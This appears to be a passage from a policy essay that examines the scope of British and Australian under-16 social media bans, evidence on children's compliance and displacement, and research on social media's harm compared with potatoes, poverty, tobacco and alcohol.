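| Education and health, such as Duolingo and Strava | Allowed | The same |
| Services made for children, such as Lego Play | Allowed | The same |

Strava shows how much the rule's coverage depends on its exemptions. It is an app for recording runs and bicycle rides, with a feed where users can like and comment on other people's exercise. Judged by those features alone, it would plausibly be covered. There may well be good reasons to leave it out, since few children lose sleep scrolling through their friends' runs. But that reason is about harm, and it would apply equally to a harmless app for sharing drawings, which has no exempt function.

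The rule leaves an odd gap for YouTube users aged about 13 to 15. YouTube Kids stays available, but informitv describes its audience as children up to about 12. YouTube also offers older children supervised accounts, which let parents follow what they watch, but a 14-year-old will lose access to these. She can use YouTube Kids or watch the main site logged out, where her parents have less control. YouTube complained that bans push children towards "anonymous, less-safe services", which might include YouTube itself when she is logged out. The government has promised further regulations by May 2027 to stop companies offering infinite feeds to people without accounts, which would partly address the problem.

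### Drawing the line by name, purpose or feature

Listing services by name is the quickest method and the easiest to enforce, because everyone knows whether a service is on the list and no company can argue that it has been misdescribed. But a list goes out of date, and it encourages lobbying because a company gains a great deal from being exempted. It also gives companies no reason to improve, as TikTok complained, since a safer product would still be covered.

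A purpose test avoids favouritism towards one company, but somebody has to decide what each service is for. The eSafety Commissioner found that Snapchat was a "Photo and Video" app in Apple's store and a "Communication" app in Google's. X had moved from the "Social" category in Google's store to "News & Magazines". If the decision relies heavily on a company's own description of its service, the company can avoid the rule by changing that description. A service may also be used for something other than its intended purpose. Sarahah, a Saudi app, was designed for anonymous feedback at work but became popular with children, who encountered bullying on it.

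Tests based on a service's features fit the reason for the rule most closely, provided that the features cause the harm. They also give companies a reason to remove those features. But the commissioner advised against relying on such a test straight away. Evidence about what any single feature does to children is thin, because features work together and affect different children differently. A company can also drop autoplay and add something that keeps children watching just as well. Companies can escape a narrow definition with a small change, while a broad one covers services that nobody is worried about.

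She suggested combining the two methods later, so that a service would need both an acceptable purpose and safe default settings for any risky features. Britain's version is less demanding because a game that qualifies for the exemption keeps it even if it has likes and algorithms. Separate regulations set out the safeguards.

Three kinds of service show how differently the methods work:

| Service | By name | By purpose | By feature |
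|---|---|---|---|
| A multiplayer game with chat | Covered only if listed | Exempt, because children go there to play | Often covered, if players see each other's creations and there are likes or a feed |
| Discord | Covered only if listed | Disputed, since it is used both for private chat and for public communities | Probably covered |
| An AI chatbot | Covered only if listed | Exempt if the rule concerns interaction between people | Exempt unless users see each other's content |

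The commissioner found that some games use badges, rewards for returning often and constant notifications to keep people playing. A quarter of Australian children in her survey said their most recent or most significant experience of cyberbullying had happened while gaming. The Scottish Games Network's *UK Under-16 Social Media Ban Excludes Games* (2026) reports that Britain's further regulations will stop strangers contacting under-16s in games and stop under-16s from livestreaming themselves or sharing their location with strangers.

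Restricting contact with strangers is a reasonable way to regulate games, because it removes that danger and still lets children play, whereas a ban on accounts would stop them playing too. The restriction also has a date, unlike the council's promise to deal with bicycles later. But the announced measures don't cover rewards for playing every day, although persuasive design is one of the government's main reasons for banning social media accounts. A parent whose son plays until three in the morning could fairly ask why a feed that keeps him awake is worse than a game that does. The government might answer that a game has an end or needs friends to be online, which is true of some games.

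Friends use Discord to talk while they play games, and strangers use it to join large communities about a shared interest. The Australian survey classed Discord as a communication platform and Steam, an online shop for games, as social media. When Australia's rule began, the regulator left Discord and Pinterest off the list of covered services. Britain expects to cover both.

Comparing Discord with WhatsApp makes it harder to explain where Britain draws the line. WhatsApp also lets users see one another's posts, react to them and publish updates that disappear after a day. Those features alone would meet the second condition, so the messaging exemption keeps WhatsApp out. The important difference seems to be that people on WhatsApp mostly talk to people whose numbers they already have, while a child on Discord can easily join a room full of strangers. The planned rule on contact with strangers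 would address that difference, which neither the feed nor the messaging exemption captures. If that rule works well, the case for also closing a 15-year-old's Discord account becomes weaker.

The British test does not cover AI chatbots, because their replies come from software. Even a child who talks to one for four hours a day sees no content from other users. A site where users publish their own chatbot characters and scroll through other people's might be covered because of its feed. The eSafety Commissioner thought that companion chatbots probably fell outside Australia's definition too, although they "may pose significant risks of harm".

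Britain is dealing with AI chatbots separately from social media. Orrick's *The UK's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026) lists romantic AI companions among the subjects that the British plans cover and the Australian ban does not, since Australia leaves wider harms to separate codes. According to the UK government's children's version of the plans, under-18s will lose access to some chatbots and chatbot features designed for adults. This age limit is higher than the one for social media and applies only to some products.

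Using two rules for two risks isn't inconsistent in itself. Chatbots differ from social media in having no audience, so a child can't be humiliated there in front of her class or count her likes. But they also carry the risk of excessive use, and some carry the risk of harmful content. The most likely gap is a chatbot that isn't designed for adults but keeps a lonely 13-year-old talking all evening. If neither rule covers it, the objection that Britain's line is inconsistent would be a good one.

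### Whether children comply, and where they go

The effect of a rule's coverage depends on whether children obey it and what they do instead. In January 2026 the Australian regulator announced that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts they had identified as belonging to under-16s. That is more than the number of Australians aged 10 to 15, so many children must have had several accounts, and the total does not show how many children stopped using the platforms. The study that found 85 percent of a group of Australian teenagers still on the restricted platforms suggests that few did, although the group was aged 12 to 17 and included some who were old enough to have accounts.

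Smaller apps such as Lemon8 and Yope rose in the download charts around the time the rule began. In January, the regulator said it had seen a jump in downloads of alternative apps but no similar jump in their use. That was only a month after the rule began, and use may have stayed low because many children still had Instagram despite the rule and so had little reason to switch.

An experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues, described in a 2023 working paper, helps to explain why children might evade a rule that many of them would welcome. American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it, but they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to give it up. If teenagers feel the same, each one who stays on a platform makes leaving less attractive to the others, and a rule that half of them ignore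 may bring less than half the benefit. The students were older than the children these rules cover, and they were stating preferences about only a few weeks.

A simple calculation shows how compliance and displacement combine. Let *c* be the share of the time on covered services that the rule ends, *s* the share of that time which moves to services the rule leaves out, and *r* the harm of an hour there compared with an hour on a covered service. Then

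share of harm prevented = c × (1 − s × r)

With invented numbers, it gives these results:

| Time on covered services that the rule ends | Share of it that moves elsewhere | Harm per hour there | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Half | Half as much | 75 percent |
| 15 percent | Half | Half as much | 11 percent |
| 15 percent | 80 percent | One and a half times as much | −3 percent |

In the second row, extending the rule to every other service would raise the harm prevented from 11 percent to at most 15 percent, even if none of the time spent on them moved elsewhere. Better age checks on the services already covered could raise it much further. Where compliance is poor, a government therefore has more to gain from enforcing the rule than from adding services such as Discord, unless the services it leaves out are much more harmful than those it covers.

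The commissioner warned that if bullying moves into private group chats, she will have less power to deal with it, because she can order the removal of a post but cannot make a messaging service act against the bully's account. For about a third of children in her survey, their most recent or most significant experience of cyberbullying had already happened on a communication platform. TikTok and YouTube have both predicted that bans will push children towards more dangerous parts of the internet. Both companies have an interest in saying so, and neither has shown how many children would go there.

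Britain's estimate of the cost to business assumes full compliance, but Australia has not come close to that. The regulations require services to take "all reasonable steps" to stop children getting round the age checks. The government has asked Ofcom to study, within a year of the regulations taking effect, how children do this, including their use of VPNs, which hide where a user is. A useful study would also follow the children who leave the services and record how they spend the time.

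## Comparing social media with other harms to children

Gaming sites and messaging apps resemble the services that an under-16 rule covers, but people also compare social media with very different things, such as poverty, cigarettes and playgrounds, both to attack the rules and to defend them. Most of these comparisons depend on how much harm social media does. The best-known attempt to put that harm in proportion compared it with eating potatoes.

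### The potato comparison

In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three large surveys of more than 355,000 American and British teenagers, conducted between 2007 and 2016. Orben gives the fullest account in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis. Researchers who use such surveys must choose which answers count as well-being, which activities count as technology use, and which facts about a family to allow for. They had made these choices differently and reached conflicting results. Orben ran every defensible combination of choices for two of the surveys, and about 20,000 of the more than 600 million that the British survey allowed. This method, called specification curve analysis, makes it harder for researchers to report only the combination that gives the result they want.

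Teenagers who used more technology typically reported slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation between them. Orben then measured the links between well-being and other things in the surveys:

| Factor | Survey | Link with lower well-being, as a multiple of the link for technology use |
|---|---|---|
| Eating potatoes | Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | 0.86 |
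| Smoking marijuana | Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | 2.70 |
| Being bullied | Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | 4.33 |
| Wearing glasses | Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | 1.45 |
| Listening to music | Monitoring the Future (US) | 32.68 |

She concluded that the effects of technology were probably "too small to warrant policy change".

Cosmos' *Teen screen use as harmful as eating potatoes* reported that technology was responsible for just 0.4 percent of the effect on young people's mental health. But the figure measures how well the time a teenager spends on devices predicts her well-being. Orben said, roughly, that it does not predict it very well, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing*. Explaining 0.4 percent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. If device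 use and well-being both follow a bell curve, about 52 percent of the heavier-using half of teenagers have below-average well-being, compared with 48 percent of the lighter-using half.

The potato comparison is a good reason to doubt that these surveys are evidence that screens do harm. Nobody thinks potatoes make teenagers unhappy, so a link of this size can easily come from something else, such as differences between families. The music figure is a reason to doubt much stronger links too, since teenagers may listen to more music because they are unhappy. However, anyone who argues that governments should leave screens alone because they allow potatoes commits the sheer size fallacy.

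### What the critics changed

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in *Why Some Researchers Think I’m Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, objected that Orben and Przybylski had included television and computer games in their technology measure and had not reported results for boys and girls separately. When Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge re-ran the analysis for girls and social media alone, they found a correlation of about 0.20. On the same bell-curve assumption, 56 percent of the heavier users would have below-average well-being, compared with 44 percent of the lighter users. Haidt thinks the fair comparison is with binge drinking or marijuana.

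Orben's own figures support this. In one American survey, the link for social media alone was small, but about six times as strong as for all technology. Haidt also notes that in 2020 Orben put the correlation between social media and lower well-being at 0.10 to 0.15 for boys and girls together. The two sides now disagree more about what causes the link than about its size.

Much of that disagreement is about which family circumstances to control for. In the British survey, the typical link was −0.068 before Orben controlled for family circumstances and −0.005 after. If a mother's depression makes her son unhappy and also leaves him alone with his phone, researchers who ignore her depression would overestimate the phone's effect. But if his scrolling causes arguments with his parents that make him unhappy, controlling for how close he is to them would remove part of the harm that researchers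 are trying to measure. Twenge, Blake, Haidt and colleagues (2020), in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, made this objection to another of Orben and Przybylski's papers, which used similar controls. *Social media and youth mental health* (2024), however, used simulated data to show that leaving out such background factors can bias the conclusions. A survey that asks about phone use, family life and unhappiness at the same time can't show which came first.

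### What a correlation can say about a ban

Neither 0.06 nor 0.20 measures how much harm social media does, even if all of the link is causal, because a correlation also depends on how many people an activity affects. Here are two invented harms:

| | Heavy scrolling | A rare assault |
|---|---|---|
| Share of teenagers affected | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| Depression among those affected | 20 percent | 40 percent |
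| Depression among everyone else | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Correlation with depression | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Variation explained | 0.9 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Extra cases per 1,000 teenagers | 10 | 3 |

The correlations are almost identical, even though the assault does three times as much damage to each victim and scrolling causes more than three times as many cases. Scrolling accounts for 10 of the 110 cases of depression in its column, or 9 percent, but explains less than 1 percent of the variation. Real data produce similarly odd rankings. In a later re-analysis of the same surveys, social media had a stronger link with girls' mental health than sexual assault did, but this doesn't mean that Instagram does a girl more harm than an assault.

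A correlation can also miss a harm that falls on everyone. If a whole class stays up late messaging and every pupil loses the same amount of sleep, heavy and light users will be equally tired and the correlation will be zero. Haidt similarly suggested in his newsletter, After Babel, that a girl who left social media in 2015 might have felt worse because her friends were still on it. But a theory that fits a large correlation, a small one or none at all is hard to test with surveys.

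*Why social media is riskier for kids than screen time*, a Gulf News opinion article about the re-analysis, reversed the potato argument. It argued that anyone who dismisses the risks of social media because the correlations are small must also dismiss the risks of many activities that public health campaigns routinely target, such as binge drinking. This objection works against someone whose only test is the size of the correlation. But governments discourage drinking because it causes car crashes and liver disease, and the evidence for those harms doesn't come from surveys of teenagers' moods.

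To justify a ban, a government needs evidence that social media causes harm, an estimate of how much the ban will reduce children's use, and some idea of what children will lose. A correlation, however strong, provides little of this information.

### The evidence by 2026

Experiments are better evidence about causes. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, a World Happiness Report chapter that they openly present as the case against social media, Haidt and Rausch (2026) cite a meta-analysis of 32 trials in which researchers randomly assigned some of the 5,544 participants to cut down on social media. Cutting down improved well-being by an average of 0.22 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how much people's scores differ).

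Haidt and Rausch calculate that giving up social media could reduce clinical depression by about a third, even though the average improvement is only 0.22 standard deviations. On a common questionnaire, the average score is 51, the standard deviation is 7, and a score below 41 suggests depression. Raising everybody's score by that much, or about 1.5 points, would cut the share below 41 from 7.7 percent to about 5 percent. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that everyone benefits equally. Participants also know whether they have given up social media, which may affect how they say they feel.

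The results also depend on which trials researchers combine. The psychologist Chris Ferguson combined 27 studies and found no clear effect. Haidt and Rausch reply that people tend to feel worse when they give up social media for less than a week and better when they give it up for longer, so Ferguson's average hid both effects.

For a rule about children, the biggest problem is the age of the participants. Orben told the Science Media Centre that she knew of no high-quality study that had removed or substantially reduced social media use among healthy under-18s and examined what happened. *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media*, which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned from a team she led, gives a similar assessment of the evidence. Orben is now helping to run a trial in Bradford. The government also commissioned Savanta's *Social Media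 Intervention Research 2026* (2026), a qualitative study in which teenagers tried restrictions such as a 15-minute daily limit. It can describe their experiences but can't measure the effect on their health.

Australia's ban could have provided evidence on the effects of using less social media, but children's habits have hardly changed. One study followed 408 adolescents from before the ban until three months after it began and found that most were still using the restricted platforms. Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

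Haidt argues that governments should not wait for proof beyond reasonable doubt, because making children wait until 16 for no good reason would do less harm than letting millions suffer if he is right. This is a fair reason to act on incomplete evidence, but it understates what some children would lose, such as isolated or disabled teenagers who may depend on friends they have only met online. The same standard of proof should apply to the claim that a ban will reduce the harm, and Australia's results so far count against that claim.

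### Poverty, exams and youth clubs

As Britain announced its ban in June 2026, the media education scholar David Buckingham asked in *Ten arguments against a social media ban* whether politicians were tackling the real causes of young people's distress. He listed child poverty, high-stakes exams, strict school discipline and an uncertain future.

If he means that the government should deal with poverty first, the argument is weak, because a government can deal with poverty and impose a ban at the same time. But he is also suggesting that poverty and exams cause the distress, and that unhappy teenagers then turn to their phones. If that is right, a ban would not address the cause of their distress.

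Haidt and Rausch compare the risk from social media with the risk from poverty. In the British survey, 14-year-old girls who spent more than five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one. The equivalent figure for poverty was 1.22. The comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because the first figure compares two extreme groups and may be inflated by girls who scroll because they are depressed. A 14-year-old's depression is much less likely to make her family poor. Poverty also damages children in many ways that a measure of depression leaves out.

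Haidt has a better reply to Buckingham. Teenagers' mental health began to worsen in several countries around 2012, and he knows of no explanation other than social media that fits all of them. British austerity can't explain the decline in Australia, but it may have contributed to the decline in Britain, which is the one a British minister has to respond to.

Britain has cut youth services heavily over the past 15 years, and Buckingham thinks teenagers meet online partly because they have so few other places to go. A ban would take away one of the places that remain. This is a good argument for reopening youth clubs along with the ban, but a weaker argument against the ban itself.

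### Why children and not adults

Buckingham also asked why the ban stops at 16. Adults can become hooked on social media too, and some research suggests that older people are more likely to fall for online scams and share misinformation. He jokingly proposed a ban for the over-60s. An academic at the University of Essex argued similarly in Stuff that platforms' business models harm users of every age.

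Social media probably harms adults too. UnHerd's *The case against social media bans* (2026) describes an experiment in which blocking mobile internet for two weeks improved the well-being of American and Canadian adults. Since the trials provide more evidence about adults than about children, a government can't justify an age limit by claiming that only children are at risk.

A state can justify an age limit by appealing to consent. It usually needs a stronger reason to stop a 40-year-old from harming herself than to stop a 12-year-old, which is why adults may buy cigarettes. Some evidence also suggests that young people are more vulnerable. Haidt and Rausch cite an analysis of over 30 European countries in which internet use lowered well-being strongly among people born after the mid-1990s but had little or even a positive effect on older adults. *Delaying children's first use of social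 media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research suggesting that the age at which children start using social media may matter for their mental health, but that parents and schools may be just as important as restricting access.

Users' consent to the risks of social media doesn't answer the journalist Michael Marshall's concern in *We can ban under 16s from social media*, because he is worried about harm to people who haven't consented. After a stabbing in Belfast in June 2026, rioters who had organised on social media went from door to door looking for immigrants. Marshall doubts that many of them were 14 or 15. But he doesn't want to ban adults from social media either. His argument supports a separate rule about what platforms promote, and it doesn't affect the case for protecting children from endless feeds.

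Buckingham also points out that nobody suddenly matures on their sixteenth birthday. The same is true of any age limit, including the one for driving, but new drivers take lessons before they drive alone. Britain's rule moves away from this kind of supervised practice by closing YouTube's supervised accounts to 14-year-olds. A limit that loosened in stages would be easier to defend.

### Gambling advertisements

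In June 2023 an Australian parliamentary committee chaired by the Labor politician Peta Murphy recommended phasing out all online gambling advertising over three years. When Parliament passed the under-16 social media law 17 months later, the government had not adopted the recommendation. Children can't legally bet, but they see betting odds when they watch football, so campaigners can reasonably ask why the government acted so much faster on social media.

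The comparison supports restricting gambling advertisements, but it gives no reason to let 12-year-olds have TikTok accounts. It may also help explain how governments choose which harms to regulate. Gambling companies pay Australian broadcasters and sports leagues, which therefore have a strong reason to resist a ban. Most of the large social media companies are foreign, and News Corp's Australian newspapers campaigned for the age limit. A government that sincerely wanted to protect children might still have chosen the restriction that was easier to pass, so the unequal treatment suggests timidity more than a pretext.

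### Playgrounds and theme parks

The Open University's *Would an under 16 social media ban be the big red button* argues that authorities would repair an unsafe playground rather than ban children from it indefinitely. It adds that the government doesn't respond to dangerous streets at night by imposing a curfew on women.

The playground comparison assumes that someone can and will make the repairs. A council has no reason to keep a broken swing in its playground, whereas social media companies make money from the features that worry the government. Councils also close dangerous playgrounds until they have fixed them. Britain's feature test could similarly restrict a service until it removes those features, but a list of banned services could not, so the comparison is a stronger objection to a list than to the feature test.

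The comparison with a curfew for women is weaker. A curfew would punish women for what men do to them, and adult women have a stronger right to go out than a 12-year-old does. The parallel is closest for grooming, where the danger comes from other people using the service, and barely applies to endless scrolling.

Marshall compares platforms with dairies, broadcasters and theme parks. If one dairy sells contaminated milk, the government shuts that dairy and leaves the others alone, so he would ban only the platforms that have put profit ahead of safety. Such a ban makes sense when one company behaves much worse than the rest. It would do less about features that nearly all platforms share, such as endless feeds, because children would find them on another platform. Theme parks also set minimum heights, which work as age limits, for rides that are safe enough for adults.

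### Tobacco

The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges told the government that children's unrestricted use of technology "ranks alongside smoking and wearing seatbelts in cars as a unifying force" for doctors. In May 2026 several British news outlets reported this as senior doctors saying that social media was as bad for children as smoking (for example, Reuters' *Social media as bad for children as smoking, British doctors say*, 2026). Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, reports in *Senior doctors didn’t say social media was as bad for children* that the academy confirmed it had not been comparing the harms.

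A comparison of the harms of social media and tobacco would have failed badly. *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026), by the anti-smoking charity Action on Smoking and Health, notes that tobacco kills nearly two-thirds of its long-term users.

The academy did compare the evidence, saying that some people had once dismissed the case against smoking as mere correlation and that the delay harmed the public. But the warnings about smoking and seat belts turned out to be right, and judging how far to trust doctors' warnings in general would also require counting the wrong ones. The early evidence on smoking was also much stronger. By 1956 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had found that heavy smokers died of lung cancer at more than 20 times the rate of non-smokers, a far bigger difference than 2.65 times. Seat belts are an awkward example for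 supporters of a ban, since they made cars safer without stopping anyone from using them.

The academy also surveyed 454 doctors, and half said that at least once a week they saw a child whose problems they suspected could be linked to screens. Any doctor who wanted to could answer, so those already worried about screens were probably more likely to take part. The Times reported the suspected links as actual ones.

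The tobacco comparison works best as a warning about companies. ASH points out that both industries lobby hard against rules that threaten their profits, and it thinks neither can be trusted to regulate itself. Haidt and Rausch describe an experiment that Meta ran in 2020, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta stopped the research, and an employee reportedly compared burying the results with what tobacco companies had done. This is a good reason to distrust the companies' assurances and to make them share their data, though how harmful their products are is a separate question.

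### Alcohol and the offline world

Supporters of a social media ban for under-16s often mention the legal age for buying alcohol. Opponents reply that age limits don't work. Laura Higson-Bliss and Louisa Street of Keele University argue in Inforrm, a media law blog, that limits on vaping and drugs have often led people to hide the behaviour. They also ask why companies that fail to enforce a minimum age of 13 would be better at enforcing 16.

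An age limit can help even if many people break it. When American states raised the drinking age to 21 in the 1980s, crashes among young drivers fell, although plenty of people under 21 kept drinking. Each drink a teenager skips makes a crash less likely, whatever her friends do. Leaving Instagram may help a girl much less if her friends stay, so an age limit that half of children ignore could work worse for social media than for alcohol. A social media age limit also reduces adults' privacy more, because a shopkeeper checks only customers who look young, while a platform may have to check everyone.

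A more general argument is that the law should treat the online and offline worlds alike. European officials promoted the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 with the slogan that what is illegal offline should be illegal online. The principle is hard to dispute for threats or images of child abuse, but it doesn't settle whether children should have accounts, because a 15-year-old can legally show her friends photographs in a park.

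Taking the comparison further requires deciding what social media resembles. The Open University article compared it to a playground and concluded that a ban was wrong. Terry Flew's *Killing the chicken to scare the monkey* (2026) compared it to cinema, television and pornography. Flew, a professor of digital communication in Sydney, points out that governments have long restricted what children may watch, and that the internet became exempt without anyone deciding it should be.

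Flew is right that having no age limit needs as much justification as having one. But film censors rate one film at a time, and a 14-year-old may still go to the cinema. His comparison with film therefore supports age ratings for videos, which the Open University article also suggests, more directly than it supports closing accounts. The case for closing accounts is stronger if the feed itself is harmful, because the harm would then remain even if every video were suitable for children.

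### Overprotected outdoors, underprotected online

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that adults overprotect children in the real world and underprotect them online. He wants more unsupervised play and later access to social media. His consistency argument would loosen one set of rules and tighten another, much as Australia did with salmon and bait fish.

Haidt and Rausch surveyed 1,013 American parents, and only 9 percent wished that bicycles had never been invented, although many children have been hurt riding them. For TikTok the figure was 62 percent, the same as for guns. These answers reflect what parents fear, and parents can misjudge risks as easily as anyone else.

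Haidt believes that children become resilient by coping with manageable risks, and the Open University article says the same about learning to behave well on the internet. It is harder for Haidt to explain why this principle shouldn't apply online, but he can point to a plausible difference. A boy who falls out of a tree learns at once what he did wrong, and trees, unlike social media, aren't designed to keep children using them. A child blackmailed by a stranger over a photograph suffers far more and learns little that a warning couldn't have taught her. The difference is much less clear for a quarrel in a group chat, which is a lot like a quarrel at school.

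Britain and Australia have acted on the online half of Haidt's advice, which costs their governments little. Safer streets, parks and youth clubs cost more. Haidt supports the ban and Buckingham opposes it, but both think children have lost too many chances to spend time together in person. A 14-year-old who loses Instagram and has no youth club to go to may watch television instead of meeting friends.
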